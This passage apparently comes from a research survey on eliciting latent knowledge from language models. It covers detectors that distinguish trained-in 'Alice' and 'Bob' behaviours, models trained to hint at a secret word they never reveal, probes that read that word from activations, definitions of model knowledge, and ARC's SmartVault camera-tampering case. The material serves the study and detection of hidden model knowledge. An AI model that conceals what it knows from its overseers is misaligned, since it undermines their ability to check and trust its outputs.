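No detector worked for every model and task. On some tasks, Llama never learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to treat them differently on sentiment and populations. The population results are hard to interpret because nearly all the easy questions had one answer and the hard ones had the other. The sentiment questions were not as imbalanced, so the poor results there are more clearly a failure of the detectors.

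Detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. With one activation-based method, the AUROC on Mistral was 84% when they agreed and 81% when they disagreed. The cases where they agree are most like the vault example, in which a real diamond and a fake one look the same on camera. But these experiments don't test the explanation-based criterion, because the detectors compare statistics of activations and don't explain any answers. The detectors that came closest to doing so estimate how much replacing each attention head's output would change the answer. They did worse overall, but were sometimes slightly better than chance where activation-based detectors were not.

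Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, hid a specific piece of information, rather than a habit, in 20 models. They trained the models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompts, so each model had to infer it from examples of hints. The models never revealed the word when asked directly. Another language model that read the hints guessed the word for 95% of the models in at least one of ten attempts.

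Cywiński and colleagues also used the logit lens, which treats the activations of an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and reads off the most likely words. It found the secret word for 35% of the models with one guess per attempt and for 75% with five. A sparse autoencoder found it for 35% with one guess and 55% with five. The number of models that appear to know their word therefore depends on how many guesses we allow. By the explanation-based criterion, a model's knowledge of the word depends instead on whether its hints can be explained without the word. The researchers read the word from the activations but didn't remove it to see whether the hints got worse.

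Probes have the same limitation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to detect whether a math problem is solvable and another to detect whether the model will say that it is. Both worked much better than chance and relied on different directions in the activations. In every model tested, it was easier to detect what the model would say than whether the problem was solvable. This supports the idea that a model can represent something without saying it, but the probes alone can't show that the model uses the information.

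### Definitions that do not use explanations

Researchers often say that a language model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But the same model may output "Berlin" here and "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to address such cases. The last column lists choices that each definition leaves open.

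| Definition and philosopher | When a model knows a claim | What remains to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief (Sartwell) | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | How much confidence is enough |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and its reasoning is at least partly interpretable | How much of the reasoning people must be able to interpret |
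| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Which part of the model is the bank |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | How to establish what the model aims at |
| Useful belief (Austin) | The model believes the claim, and this probably leads to other correct and relevant beliefs | Which beliefs are relevant, and how often they must be correct |

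Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two groups preferred different definitions. The second definition is closest to the explanation-based criterion because it requires some account of how the model reached its answer. But a rationale produced afterward can satisfy it, even if the model didn't use that rationale.

Definitions based on a model's outputs need a cutoff too. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) asks a Llama model for the codes of medical and biological terms. The model counts as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers is correct, and a high degree of it if more than about 10% are. As with surprise accounting, the verdict depends on how many outputs we count. A model that gives the right code 1% of the time has a 39% chance of passing with 50 answers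 and 99% with 500. The rule makes sense for long codes, which are hard to guess, but a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would almost always pass.

A model's knowledge can also show up in its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compares real and invented historical events in a model trained on classical Chinese. The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented events, or about 1.3 more bits per token. The model also expressed more doubt on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, apparently because phrases of doubt are a convention of classical writing. Its stated confidence would therefore have been a misleading measure of what it knew. But perplexity was even higher for partly invented events than for entirely invented ones, so it doesn't simply track how much of a story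 is true.

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a model implicitly knows the answer to a question if an algorithm can work it out from the model's probabilities with a fixed amount of computation. This includes answers that the model can't report itself, such as the exact probability it gives to a sentence. What counts as knowledge again depends on the limit on computation. If the limit is high enough, an algorithm could solve a math problem without any help from the model, and the answer would still count as the model's knowledge.

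Most of these definitions are hard to apply to the SmartVault, because its predictor produces only video. Its output doesn't include the sentence "someone has tampered with a camera" or a probability for it. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 concession does apply. By that standard, the predictor doesn't know about tampering if no classifier can efficiently learn to recognize it, even from perfect labels. The standard doesn't require an explanation, but someone has to decide how accurate the classifier must be and how much training counts as efficient. ARC had no strong argument that such classifiers are always possible or that good explanations are, but it suspected that an argument for the first claim would probably also establish the second.
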